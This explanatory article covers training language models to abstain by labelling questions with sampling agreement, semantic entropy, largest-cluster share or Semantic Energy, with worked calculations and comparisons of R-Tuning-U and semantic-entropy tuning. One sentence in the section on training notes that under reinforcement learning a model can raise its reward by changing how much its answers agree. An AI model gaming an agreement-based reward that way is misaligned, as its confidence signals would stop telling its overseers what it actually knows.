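# Sampling consistency and semantic entropy as labels for training language models to say "I don't know"

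## Why would a model's agreement with itself show what it does not know?

Abstention tuning is further training that teaches a language model to decline some questions, for example by replying "I don't know", and to answer the rest. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is true, and a plausible falsehood can do damage in medicine or law, so a model that declines the questions it would get wrong is safer to use. To train one, developers need a set of questions sorted by whether the model should answer or decline them. They can sort the questions by checking the model's answers against a key. They can also use a family of methods that needs no key, in which they ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign that it does not know.

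### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, *Semantic Uncertainty*, 2023). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a question, though there are too many to list.

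Sampling means drawing an answer from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how closely the draws follow it. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the next word is "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. At temperature 1, the draws follow these probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they flatten to about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same answer each time.

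At temperatures above zero, repeated samples can differ, and how much they differ depends on how the model distributes probability over possible continuations. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many texts about the player puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread over many professions, and the model will probably produce a wrong one.

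### The trouble with gold answers

Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers never shows the model an admission of ignorance, and Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that this teaches it to guess. They ran the model once over the training questions and compared each reply with the gold answer, the reference answer supplied with the dataset. They put questions with matching replies in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set, then trained the model to express confidence on the first set and doubt on the second. A gold-answer label comes from this kind of check, whereas an agreement label comes from comparing the model's answers with one another.

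In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) give the cost of gold answers as a main reason for not using them. Trivia datasets already include answers, but an expert has to write them for a new set of clinical or legal questions.

Many questions have no answer key, but a model's agreement with itself can still be scored on them, even if nobody has ever answered them. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that would work even where humans might not know the answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) suggest using questions written by another language model, which would allow much larger training sets.

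Gold-answer labels can also be wrong even when the answer key is right. The rules for deciding whether a free-form reply matches the reference can be crude. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, counted a reply as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference was above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels can also depend on chance. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Checking a single reply against the key would label this question "answer" or "abstain" depending on which reply was sampled, even though the model was the same. Checking many samples removes most of this chance variation but still requires the key.

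Kossen and colleagues also argue that a model should find it easier to learn to predict how far its answers agree than whether they are correct, because agreement is a property of the model, while correctness depends partly on the outside world. However, agreement is only a proxy for correctness, and testing whether a tuned model declines the right questions still requires gold answers.

### Calibration

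The working assumption is that a model gives the same answer each time when it knows the answer, and different answers when it does not. "Know" here means only that the model assigns most of its probability to the right answer. In an example from Kossen and colleagues, a model asked three times for the capital of France replies "Paris, Paris, Paris" if it knows and "Naples, Rome, Berlin" if it does not.

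Calibration links agreement among a model's answers to their truth. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often they are true, so that statements given a probability of 0.8 are true 80% of the time. Sampling alone does not guarantee this link, because a model that puts most of its probability on a wrong answer will usually repeat that answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if it could see the lettered options. They did not expect the same without visible options, because one answer can take many forms ("Washington", or "George Washington, the first US president") and the probability is divided among them.

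Grouping the samples by meaning avoids that difficulty. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them this way, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions where that share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they found that base models (those with no training beyond predicting text) were nearly always semantically calibrated when answering directly, even those with under a billion parameters.

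The proposed explanation starts from the training objective, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its penalty by moving a little probability away from its most likely answer whenever its confidence is 70%. Long training should already have made such a simple adjustment. The argument assumes that the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first token, but not that it can predict which answer is right.

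Two common practices, instruction training and step-by-step reasoning, break the pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruction-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration was still fairly good after training to imitate example answers, but a later stage of training on human preferences between pairs of answers damaged it badly. This matters in practice because the models that people tune to abstain have often had instruction training already. Tjandra and colleagues, for instance, used the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B. Reasoning step by step before answering also harmed calibration in mathematics. On grade-school problems, base models that reasoned this way were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but only a weak plurality of the samples gave it.

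Agreement labels can tolerate considerable miscalibration, since they only require wrong answers to scatter more than right ones. If a model is about equally overconfident on all questions, requiring more agreement before labelling a question "answer" can compensate. A threshold is useless only when wrong answers are as unanimous as right ones. Kuhn and colleagues measured the scatter by sampling ten answers per question from a 30-billion-parameter model. On trivia, its answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings on questions it got wrong, against 1.89 on those it got right. On questions about a passage provided to the model, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are differences between averages, and any threshold will mislabel many questions.

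### Four kinds of question

Training questions fall into four cells, depending on whether the model's sampled answers agree with each other and whether its default answer (the one it gives at or near temperature zero) is right. The counts below are invented for a set of 100 questions.

| | Default answer right | Default answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Samples agree** | Consistent and right: 50, labelled "answer" | Consistent but wrong: 10, wrongly labelled "answer" |
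| **Samples disagree** | Inconsistent but right: 12, wrongly labelled "abstain" | Inconsistent and wrong: 28, labelled "abstain" |

Whoever makes agreement labels sees only the rows. Telling the columns apart takes gold answers.

Questions can end up in the "inconsistent but right" cell because the model is unsure and the answer it gives most often happens to be correct, or because the comparison between answers is faulty. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The procedure counted these as different meanings, so the model appeared to be guessing even though its answer was correct.

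The "consistent but wrong" cell is the more dangerous one, because training on it teaches the model to give false answers. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and not mistakes a model learned from its training data, such as popular misconceptions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that semantic entropy, the best-known measure of disagreement in meaning, did little better than chance and sometimes worse at detecting errors that a model repeats in every sample.

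Even a perfectly calibrated model would give the same wrong answer in all its samples for some questions. If its most likely answer has a 90% probability, that answer is wrong one time in ten, but ten samples will all give it about a third of the time.

Now suppose that a tuned model follows these labels exactly. Three quantities describe the result:

- Coverage, the fraction of questions it answers, is 60 out of 100, or 60%.
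- Risk, the fraction of answered questions that it gets wrong, is 10 out of 60, or 17%. Before tuning, when it answered everything, its risk was 38%.
- Over-abstention is the declining of questions it would have got right. There are 12 of these out of 62, or 19%.

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, lists these measures or close equivalents along with a dozen others. Risk means little without coverage. Tjandra and colleagues compare a model that answers all 2,500 questions in a test with one that answers only ten, where both are right on 70% of the questions they answer. Both have a risk of 30%, but the second is nearly useless because it leaves almost every question unanswered.

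Another measure, AUROC, evaluates the disagreement score without a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen question it gets right, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table has 38 wrong questions and 62 right ones, which form 38 × 62 = 2,356 pairs. In 1,400 of them (28 × 50), the samples disagree on the wrong question and agree on the right one. Another 836 pairs are ties. The AUROC is therefore (1,400 + 418) / 2,356, or 0.77. Real scores have more than two levels and so produce fewer ties. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, using open models from 2023.

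### From detecting errors to labelling training data

The idea was a by-product of an attempt to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled up to 40 chains of reasoning per problem and took a majority vote on the answer. They noticed that larger majorities went with higher accuracy on grade-school mathematics, and suggested that low agreement could help a model "know when it doesn't know". In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues turned agreement in meaning into an uncertainty score, and Manakul and colleagues checked each sentence of biographies written by GPT-3 against 20 further samples. Farquhar and colleagues extended the meaning-based score to more tasks and longer texts in 2024. Researchers still use such detectors, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) includes one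 that compares a temperature-zero answer with samples drawn at high temperature.

All of these methods flag an answer after the model has produced it and leave the model unchanged. By late 2023, Zhang and colleagues had used disagreement between sampled answers to create training labels, in a variant of R-Tuning. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.7 and put the half of the questions with the most disagreement into the uncertain set. This variant compared answers by their wording and still included the gold answers in the training text. Tjandra and colleagues compared answers by meaning. They trained the model on its own default answer when the samples agreed and on "I don't know the answer" when the samples disagreed, so the training examples contained no gold answers.

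## How is agreement turned into an uncertainty score?

To label questions by agreement, a developer needs one number per question and a threshold that separates the questions to answer from those to decline. Researchers commonly use three scores. String entropy measures how much the sampled answers vary in wording, and semantic entropy measures how much they vary in meaning. The largest-cluster share is the fraction of samples that give the most common meaning. Scores based on wording can differ greatly from scores based on meaning, even for the same samples.

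### The three formulas

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. For K possible outcomes, its maximum is ln K, reached when all are equally likely. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of outcomes, so a distribution with an entropy of 0.69 nats has about two effective outcomes, the same as a fair coin toss.

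M sampled answers to one question can be sorted into semantic clusters, which are groups of answers that mean the same thing. Here c is the number of samples with a given wording, and n is the number in a given cluster.

- String entropy = −Σ (c/M) ln(c/M), summed over the distinct wordings.
- Semantic entropy = −Σ (n/M) ln(n/M), summed over the clusters.
- Largest-cluster share = n/M for the biggest cluster.

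Zhang and colleagues used string entropy to pick the uncertain half of their training questions. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) drew 20 answers to a question about a single fact and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

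All three scores are estimates from a handful of samples. Calculating the entropies exactly would require summing over every answer the model could give, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens. A small sample tends to understate the entropy because it may miss rare answers.

### Sorting answers by meaning

One statement entails another if the second follows logically from the first. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. The test needs both directions because a longer answer often entails a shorter one. Suppose the question is whom Simple Simon met on his way to the fair. One sample names a pie-man, and another names a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. The second answer entails the first but not vice versa, so they belong in different clusters. Tjandra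 and colleagues included this pair among six worked examples in the instructions for their entailment judge.

The procedure also gives the judge the question along with the two answers, because an answer may entail nothing by itself. For example, "Paris" alone is not a statement, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

The judge is usually a second language model. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa-large (1.5 billion parameters) trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers after finding that its judgments agreed well with human raters' judgments. Tjandra and colleagues computed their scores twice, once with DeBERTa and once with Llama 3 70B. Any mistake by the judge changes the clusters and therefore the score.

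With a judge in place, the clustering itself is a simple greedy procedure, meaning that it places each answer once and never revises the choice:

1. The first answer starts the first cluster.
2. The judge compares the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster in turn.
3. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no answers are left.

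Comparing against one member of each cluster is enough if sameness of meaning is transitive, so that whenever A means the same as B and B the same as C, A also means the same as C. A real judge's verdicts are not always transitive, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but did not find it a noticeable problem in practice.

### A worked example

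Suppose a model gives these ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" The third column counts the existing clusters the judge must check before placing each answer.

| Draw | Answer | Comparisons | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra | 0 | A (new) |
| 2 | Sydney | 1 | B (new) |
| 3 | It's Canberra | 1 | A |
| 4 | Canberra | 1 | A |
| 5 | Melbourne | 2 | C (new) |
| 6 | Canberra is the capital of Australia | 1 | A |
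| 7 | Sydney | 2 | B |
| 8 | The capital is Canberra | 1 | A |
| 9 | Canberra | 1 | A |
| 10 | It's Sydney | 2 | B |

The procedure needs 12 comparisons, each with up to two entailment checks, whereas comparing every pair would take 45. It ends with clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

and the largest-cluster share is 0.6.

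The same ten answers come in seven wordings. "Canberra" appears three times, "Sydney" twice and the other five once each. The string entropy is

−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.32 + 1.15 = 1.83 nats

The string entropy is equivalent to a choice among about 6.3 equally likely answers, and the semantic entropy to a choice among about 2.5. The two entropies differ by 0.94 nats, which is exactly the average entropy of the wordings within each cluster, weighted by cluster size. Semantic entropy can therefore never exceed string entropy on the same samples, and the two are equal when every cluster has only one wording. The difference contains no information about which city the model would name.

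One compromise between the two ways of comparing, which Tian and colleagues tried, is to treat two answers as equivalent if they contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the" and "is". In the example, this would merge "It's Canberra" with "Canberra" but leave each of the two longer sentences about Canberra on its own, so the largest share would drop from 0.6 to 0.4.

Grouping answers by meaning improves error detection, though the gain varies with the setting. Kuhn and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a wording-level entropy computed from the model's probabilities, using a 30-billion-parameter model from 2022. Semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.83 on trivia questions, which have very short answers, and from 0.75 to 0.77 on questions about a passage. In later experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, where the models answered in full sentences, average AUROC rose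 from 0.69 to 0.79. A plausible reason for the larger gain is that a sentence can be reworded in more ways than a name can.

### Counting samples or weighting them by probability

The formulas above give every sample equal weight, as in the discrete version of semantic entropy. The original version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the different sampled wordings in each cluster, then computes the entropy from those sums.

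Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two answers, which mean the same thing, gives clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

The discrete version uses an answer's frequency among the samples as an estimate of its probability, so it is noisier than the weighted version but approaches the same score with many samples. In the same example, if three samples happen to produce each wording once, the weighted version already gives 0.33, while the discrete version counts two samples for Paris and one for London and gives 0.64. Over many samples, the model will produce "London" only about one time in ten, so the frequencies approach 0.9 and 0.1 and the discrete score approaches 0.33 as well.

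The discrete version works when only a model's text output is available. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it because GPT-4 did not reveal its output probabilities at the time. They found that it performed about as well as the weighted version on models where they could compute both.

The weighted version also has trouble with answers of different lengths, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities and so shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a twenty-token answer has about 0.12. A common remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.9 for both answers. The results are no longer true probabilities, since three such answers in different clusters would add up to 2.7. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rescale the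 cluster totals to sum to one. They also say that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. Kossen and colleagues point out that discrete entropy avoids the problem.

Anyone implementing the weighted version should also check which formula the code uses, because the 2023 and 2024 papers differ. The formula printed in the 2023 paper for estimating entropy from samples averages −ln p over the clusters found, with equal weight for each cluster. For the Paris example, this gives 1.20, but the definition of entropy requires 0.33. The 2024 formula gives the correct value because it weights each cluster by its probability.

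Both versions are still in use. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, computes semantic entropy from sequence probabilities. *HalluScan* (2026) computes it from sample counts and divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the 0.90 nats of the Canberra example become 0.39. Tjandra and colleagues used the discrete version for their abstention labels, although their model was open and they could have read its probabilities.

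### When entropy and largest-cluster share disagree

Semantic entropy and largest-cluster share often rank questions in the same order, but the rankings can differ. The table shows both measures for several ways ten samples can split into clusters, from lowest to highest entropy.

| Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy (nats) | Largest-cluster share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
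| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 | 0.1 |

With ten samples, an even split between two answers has barely more entropy than an 8/1/1 split (0.69 against 0.64), but the share of samples giving the most common answer differs widely (0.5 against 0.8). The two scores can even rank questions in opposite orders. A 5/5 split has lower entropy than a 7/1/1/1 split, although a clear majority of samples agree in the 7/1/1/1 split.

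This disagreement affects the labels. An entropy threshold of 0.7 would label the 5/5 question "answer" and the 7/1/1/1 question "abstain". These labels are the wrong way round for a semantically calibrated model, whose largest-cluster share matches its accuracy. Its most common answer would be right 50% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. If the aim is to decline questions where the most common answer is probably wrong, the share is the more direct score, and its threshold is easy to interpret.

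Unlike the share, entropy depends on how the minority answers are distributed. If six of ten samples agree, the share is 0.6, but the entropy is 0.67 if the other four all give one rival answer and 1.23 if they give four different ones. This could help with an uncalibrated model if scattered minority answers are a sign of guessing. Kuhn and colleagues tested a simpler score, the number of clusters regardless of size. Its AUROC was 0.79 on trivia and 0.66 on questions about a passage, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 for semantic entropy. Cluster sizes clearly matter, but this comparison does not show whether entropy or share uses them better.

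### What the score leaves out

Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty about a question and does not evaluate any particular answer. In the Australian example, "Canberra" and "Melbourne" both get a score of 0.90, although six samples support the first and only one supports the second. This suits abstention tuning, which also labels the question. However, the score does not assess the default answer, which the model learns to give and which may not belong to the largest cluster. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4, "Canberra" 0.3 and "It's Canberra" 0.3. Canberra is the more likely meaning, at 0.6, but at temperature zero the model starts with its most likely first word and replies "Sydney".

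None of the three scores depends on which answer is true. If the model had named Sydney six times and Canberra three times, every number in the example would be the same. A model that named Sydney ten times would have an entropy of zero and a share of 1, the same as a model that named Canberra ten times.

Clustering also ignores degrees of similarity. Two dates a day apart count as just as different as two dates a century apart. Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, two newer scores described in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), keep this information by using graded similarities between pairs of answers.

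### Semantic Energy

When all samples agree, a score based on cluster counts cannot detect uncertainty, but the model's internal computation may still show signs of it. In their survey of uncertainty methods, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) argue that information is lost at each step from a model's internal state to its token probabilities and then to the meanings of its answers. In their example, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its internal state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

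One of these losses occurs when the model calculates its token probabilities. It gives each token a raw score, called a logit. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they preserve the differences between the logits but lose their overall level. For example, logits of 12, 10 and 8 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and so do logits of 6, 4 and 2.

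Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to use that level. They draw on earlier work with other neural networks, which found higher logits on inputs that resembled the training data than on unfamiliar ones. Their method samples and clusters the answers as before. For each answer, it averages the logits of the tokens the model chose and reverses the sign, and the result is the answer's energy. The energy of a cluster is the sum over its answers divided by the total number of samples:

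energy of a cluster = −(1/M) Σ (average logit of each answer in the cluster)

Lower energy means more confidence. Suppose ten samples agree on one question with an average logit of 20, and ten agree on another with an average logit of 15. Semantic entropy is zero for both, but the energies are −20 and −15, so the second answer appears less reliable. Energy also depends on cluster size, so a cluster with an average logit of 20 that contained only six of ten samples would have an energy of −12. Unlike semantic entropy, energy is calculated for a particular answer, using the cluster that contains it.

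Ma and colleagues tested the method on two open models, using trivia questions in English and factual questions in Chinese. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The last column covers only questions where all samples had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is always zero on these questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, unanimous samples only |
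|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, English | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

The improvement is consistent but modest, although on unanimous questions the baseline provides no information. An AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 means a wrong unanimous answer would look more reliable than a right one in at least a third of comparisons. The main comparison also included only one established method, semantic entropy.

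Using logits also has a theoretical weakness, because the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities and so does not directly control the overall level of the logits. Ma and colleagues concede that logits behave like energies only as a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise a network. A threshold chosen for one model therefore may not work for another.

Semantic Energy also requires the model's logits, so it cannot be used with models that return only text. Ma and colleagues tested it as a detector of wrong answers and did not use it to label training data. Its most obvious use in labelling would be to separate more trustworthy from less trustworthy cases among questions whose sampled answers all agree, since counting samples cannot distinguish them. Hallucinations that a model repeats with confidence remain difficult to identify, according to *From Tokens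 to Semantics*, published a year later.

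## How does the score become training for "I don't know"?

To train on an uncertainty score, a developer has to decide which reply the model should learn for each question. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer scores all the training questions in advance, writes a target reply for each one and trains the model to reproduce the targets. In reinforcement learning, the model answers questions during training without written targets, and a reward based on the agreement among its answers makes some replies more likely and others less likely. Scores computed in advance stay fixed, but under reinforcement learning the model can increase its reward by changing how much its answers agree.

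### R-Tuning-U

R-Tuning-U is the version of R-Tuning in which Zhang and colleagues sorted the training questions by disagreement instead of checking answers against a key. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question at temperature 0.7.
2. Compute the string entropy of the ten answers.
3. Rank the questions by entropy. The most uncertain half form the uncertain set, and the rest form the certain set.
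4. Write a training text for each question. It contains the question, the gold answer, a line asking whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am unsure" for the uncertain set or "I am sure" for the certain set.
5. Fine-tune the model on these texts, counting only the answer and the statement of certainty in the loss.

Agreement among the samples determines only the last few words of each training text. The question about Australia's capital had a string entropy of 1.83 nats. If that put it in the uncertain half, the model would learn to reply "Canberra" and then "I am unsure", even if it had named Sydney in most of its samples. The tuned model still answers every question, so abstention means discarding the answers it marks "unsure".

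In an experiment with gold-answer labels, Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the gold answers to uncertain questions with one of 16 admissions of ignorance, such as "It is not known". They preferred the longer format because replacement wastes gold answers. Replacement also produces a model that never gives both an answer and an expression of doubt, which makes it hard to rank the answers by confidence. Later agreement-based methods still adopted replacement because it needs no gold answers for the questions the model should decline. Zhang and colleagues list the same advantage for R-Tuning-U, but the format they describe for it includes the gold answer to every question.

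Splitting the questions in half also ignores how much the model knows. Before tuning, their smallest model, OpenLLaMA-3B, got 21% of questions right on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. If it did about as well on the training questions, at least 29% of them would end with "I am sure" even though the model got them wrong. If a model got 80% of the questions right, the same rule would mark at least 30% of them "unsure" even though the model got them right.

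### Semantic-entropy tuning

Tjandra and colleagues removed the gold answers from the training text and replaced the fixed half with a threshold, τ. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Generate a standard response (the model's default answer) to each training question at temperature 0.1.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1.0.
3. Sort the ten answers into semantic clusters and compute the discrete semantic entropy.
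4. If the entropy is above τ, make "I don't know the answer" the target. Otherwise, make the standard response the target.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and their targets.

The Canberra example has a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats, so the model would learn to say it doesn't know if τ were 0.75, but would learn to repeat its standard response, whether that was Canberra or Sydney, if τ were 1.

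The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning, called cross-entropy:

L(θ) = −Σ_q Σ_t ln p_θ(y_t | prompt, q, y₁ … y_{t−1})

Here q runs over the training questions, y_t is the t-th token of the target for q, and p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that token. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the targets.

The first token of the reply largely determines whether the model answers or abstains. Suppose that, before tuning, the model starts its reply with "I" with probability 0.01 and with the first word of its standard response with probability 0.9. The first token then contributes 4.6 to the loss if the target is the abstention phrase, but only 0.11 if the target is the standard response. The questions labelled "abstain" therefore drive most of the early training.

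After that, the model can reduce the loss further by learning which questions go with which target. If it cannot tell a group of questions apart and 70% of them have the abstention target, the loss is lowest when it gives the abstention phrase a probability of 70% on all of them. At temperature zero, which Tjandra and colleagues used for testing, it would then decline every question in the group. A few random labelling errors may therefore do little harm, because correct labels on similar questions outweigh them, but this does not happen when the errors are concentrated on one kind of question.

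Tjandra and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B separately on each of four datasets, using 2,000 questions and seven passes through the data. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Even after training converged, the tuned models did not reproduce their training targets exactly. A tuned model's coverage and risk will therefore differ from what its labels alone would imply.

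They also rebuilt R-Tuning-U for comparison. Their version keeps string entropy but uses a threshold, the abstention phrase and the model's own responses. The original procedure trained on gold answers, so these results don't measure its performance.

The same kind of target works with other scores. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) generated one answer per question at temperature zero and averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens. They gave the lowest-scoring fraction of questions the target "I'm not sure" and kept the model's own answer as the target for the rest. This score requires no repeated sampling or clustering, but it doesn't measure agreement between answers.

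| Method | Score | Uncertain questions | Target if uncertain | Target otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning-U, original | String entropy | Most uncertain half | Gold answer, "I am unsure" | Gold answer, "I am sure" |
| R-Tuning-U, rebuilt | String entropy | Above a threshold | "I don't know the answer" | Model's standard response |
| Semantic-entropy tuning | Semantic entropy | Above a threshold | "I don't know the answer" | Model's standard response |
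| Log-probability tuning | Mean log-probability of one answer | Lowest-scoring fraction | "I'm not sure" | Model's own answer |

### Training on unchecked answers

In semantic-entropy tuning, nobody checks the standard responses before they become targets, so the model trains on some of its own mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 60 were labeled "answer" and the model was wrong on ten of them, so one in six of the answers it learned to give would be false.

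The proportion can be much higher. Asaria and colleagues report that the model answered 36% of all their questions wrongly and too confidently for their score to flag, and they acknowledge that their method trains the model on such answers. This figure must come from a looser threshold than the one in their main comparison, where the tuned models answered only 8% to 38% of the questions and got most of those right.

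Training on the model's own responses still has an advantage besides avoiding the cost of gold answers. If the target is a correct answer that the model does not know, training teaches it to state something it has no basis for, which is the habit of guessing that R-Tuning was meant to prevent. The model's own responses add no new facts, so the model mainly learns when to decline.

Training a model on a wrong answer it is already likely to give also changes it little, because a token with a probability of 0.9 contributes only 0.11 to the loss. In a control experiment that supports this, Asaria and colleagues fine-tuned six models on the models' own answers to every question, with no abstention targets. The error rate rose in four models and fell in two, by no more than about four percentage points in any of them. The greater harm is probably that these examples teach the model to answer questions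 it gets wrong, so it doesn't learn to decline them.

### Choosing the threshold with gold answers

Semantic-entropy tuning labels its training questions without gold answers, but choosing the threshold τ requires them. Tjandra and colleagues trained a separate model for each of nine values of τ from 0.25 to 2.25, which cover almost the whole useful range. With ten samples, the lowest entropy above zero is 0.33, so a threshold of 0.25 labels a question "abstain" if even one sample differs in meaning. A threshold of 2.25 does so only if all ten answers have different meanings.

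They then compared the nine models on 500 validation questions with gold answers, using Llama 3 8B to judge whether each answer matched the reference. They chose the threshold with the lowest accuracy-engagement distance (AED), a measure they introduced:

AED = √[(I² + (N − C)²) / 2N²]

N is the number of questions, C the number the model answers correctly and I the number it answers incorrectly. The distance is 0 if the model answers every question correctly, 0.71 if it declines them all and 1 if it answers them all incorrectly.

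In the example of 100 questions, the model gave 62 right and 38 wrong answers before tuning, for an AED of 0.38. Following the agreement labels would leave 50 right and 10 wrong answers, for an AED of 0.36. Wrong answers would fall by almost three-quarters, but the AED would improve only slightly because the model would also lose 12 right answers. Losing one more right answer would then add 101 to the sum in the numerator, while avoiding one more wrong answer would subtract only 19. Selecting by AED therefore favours thresholds that decline few questions. A hospital that cared more about errors than coverage might choose a different threshold from the same nine models.

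The pipeline therefore still needs gold answers, though fewer than R-Tuning, which would use them for all 2,000 training questions. Choosing one of nine thresholds takes much less information than labelling 2,000 questions, so fewer than 500 validation questions might be enough. Asaria and colleagues also relied on gold answers to choose their threshold, which they set so that coverage would roughly match that of a model trained on gold-answer labels.

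A developer could avoid needing gold answers by fixing the fraction of questions to decline, as in R-Tuning-U, but this has the drawbacks described above. The developer could instead derive the threshold from the penalty for wrong answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical rule. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining scores zero, then answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The cutoff is 0.5 if λ is 1 and 0.8 if λ is 4. For a semantically calibrated model, the largest-cluster share estimates this probability, so the developer could label a question "answer" whenever the share exceeds the cutoff. But many instruction-trained models are overconfident, and checking whether a particular model is calibrated still requires gold answers.

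### Rewarding agreement during training

Labels made in advance describe the model as it was before tuning. *Semantic Entropy as a Regularizer for LLM Calibration* (2026), a blog post, argues that these labels go out of date because training changes both what the model can answer and how confident it should be. *KARL* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, avoids relabelling the dataset by using answers sampled during training to estimate what the model currently knows.

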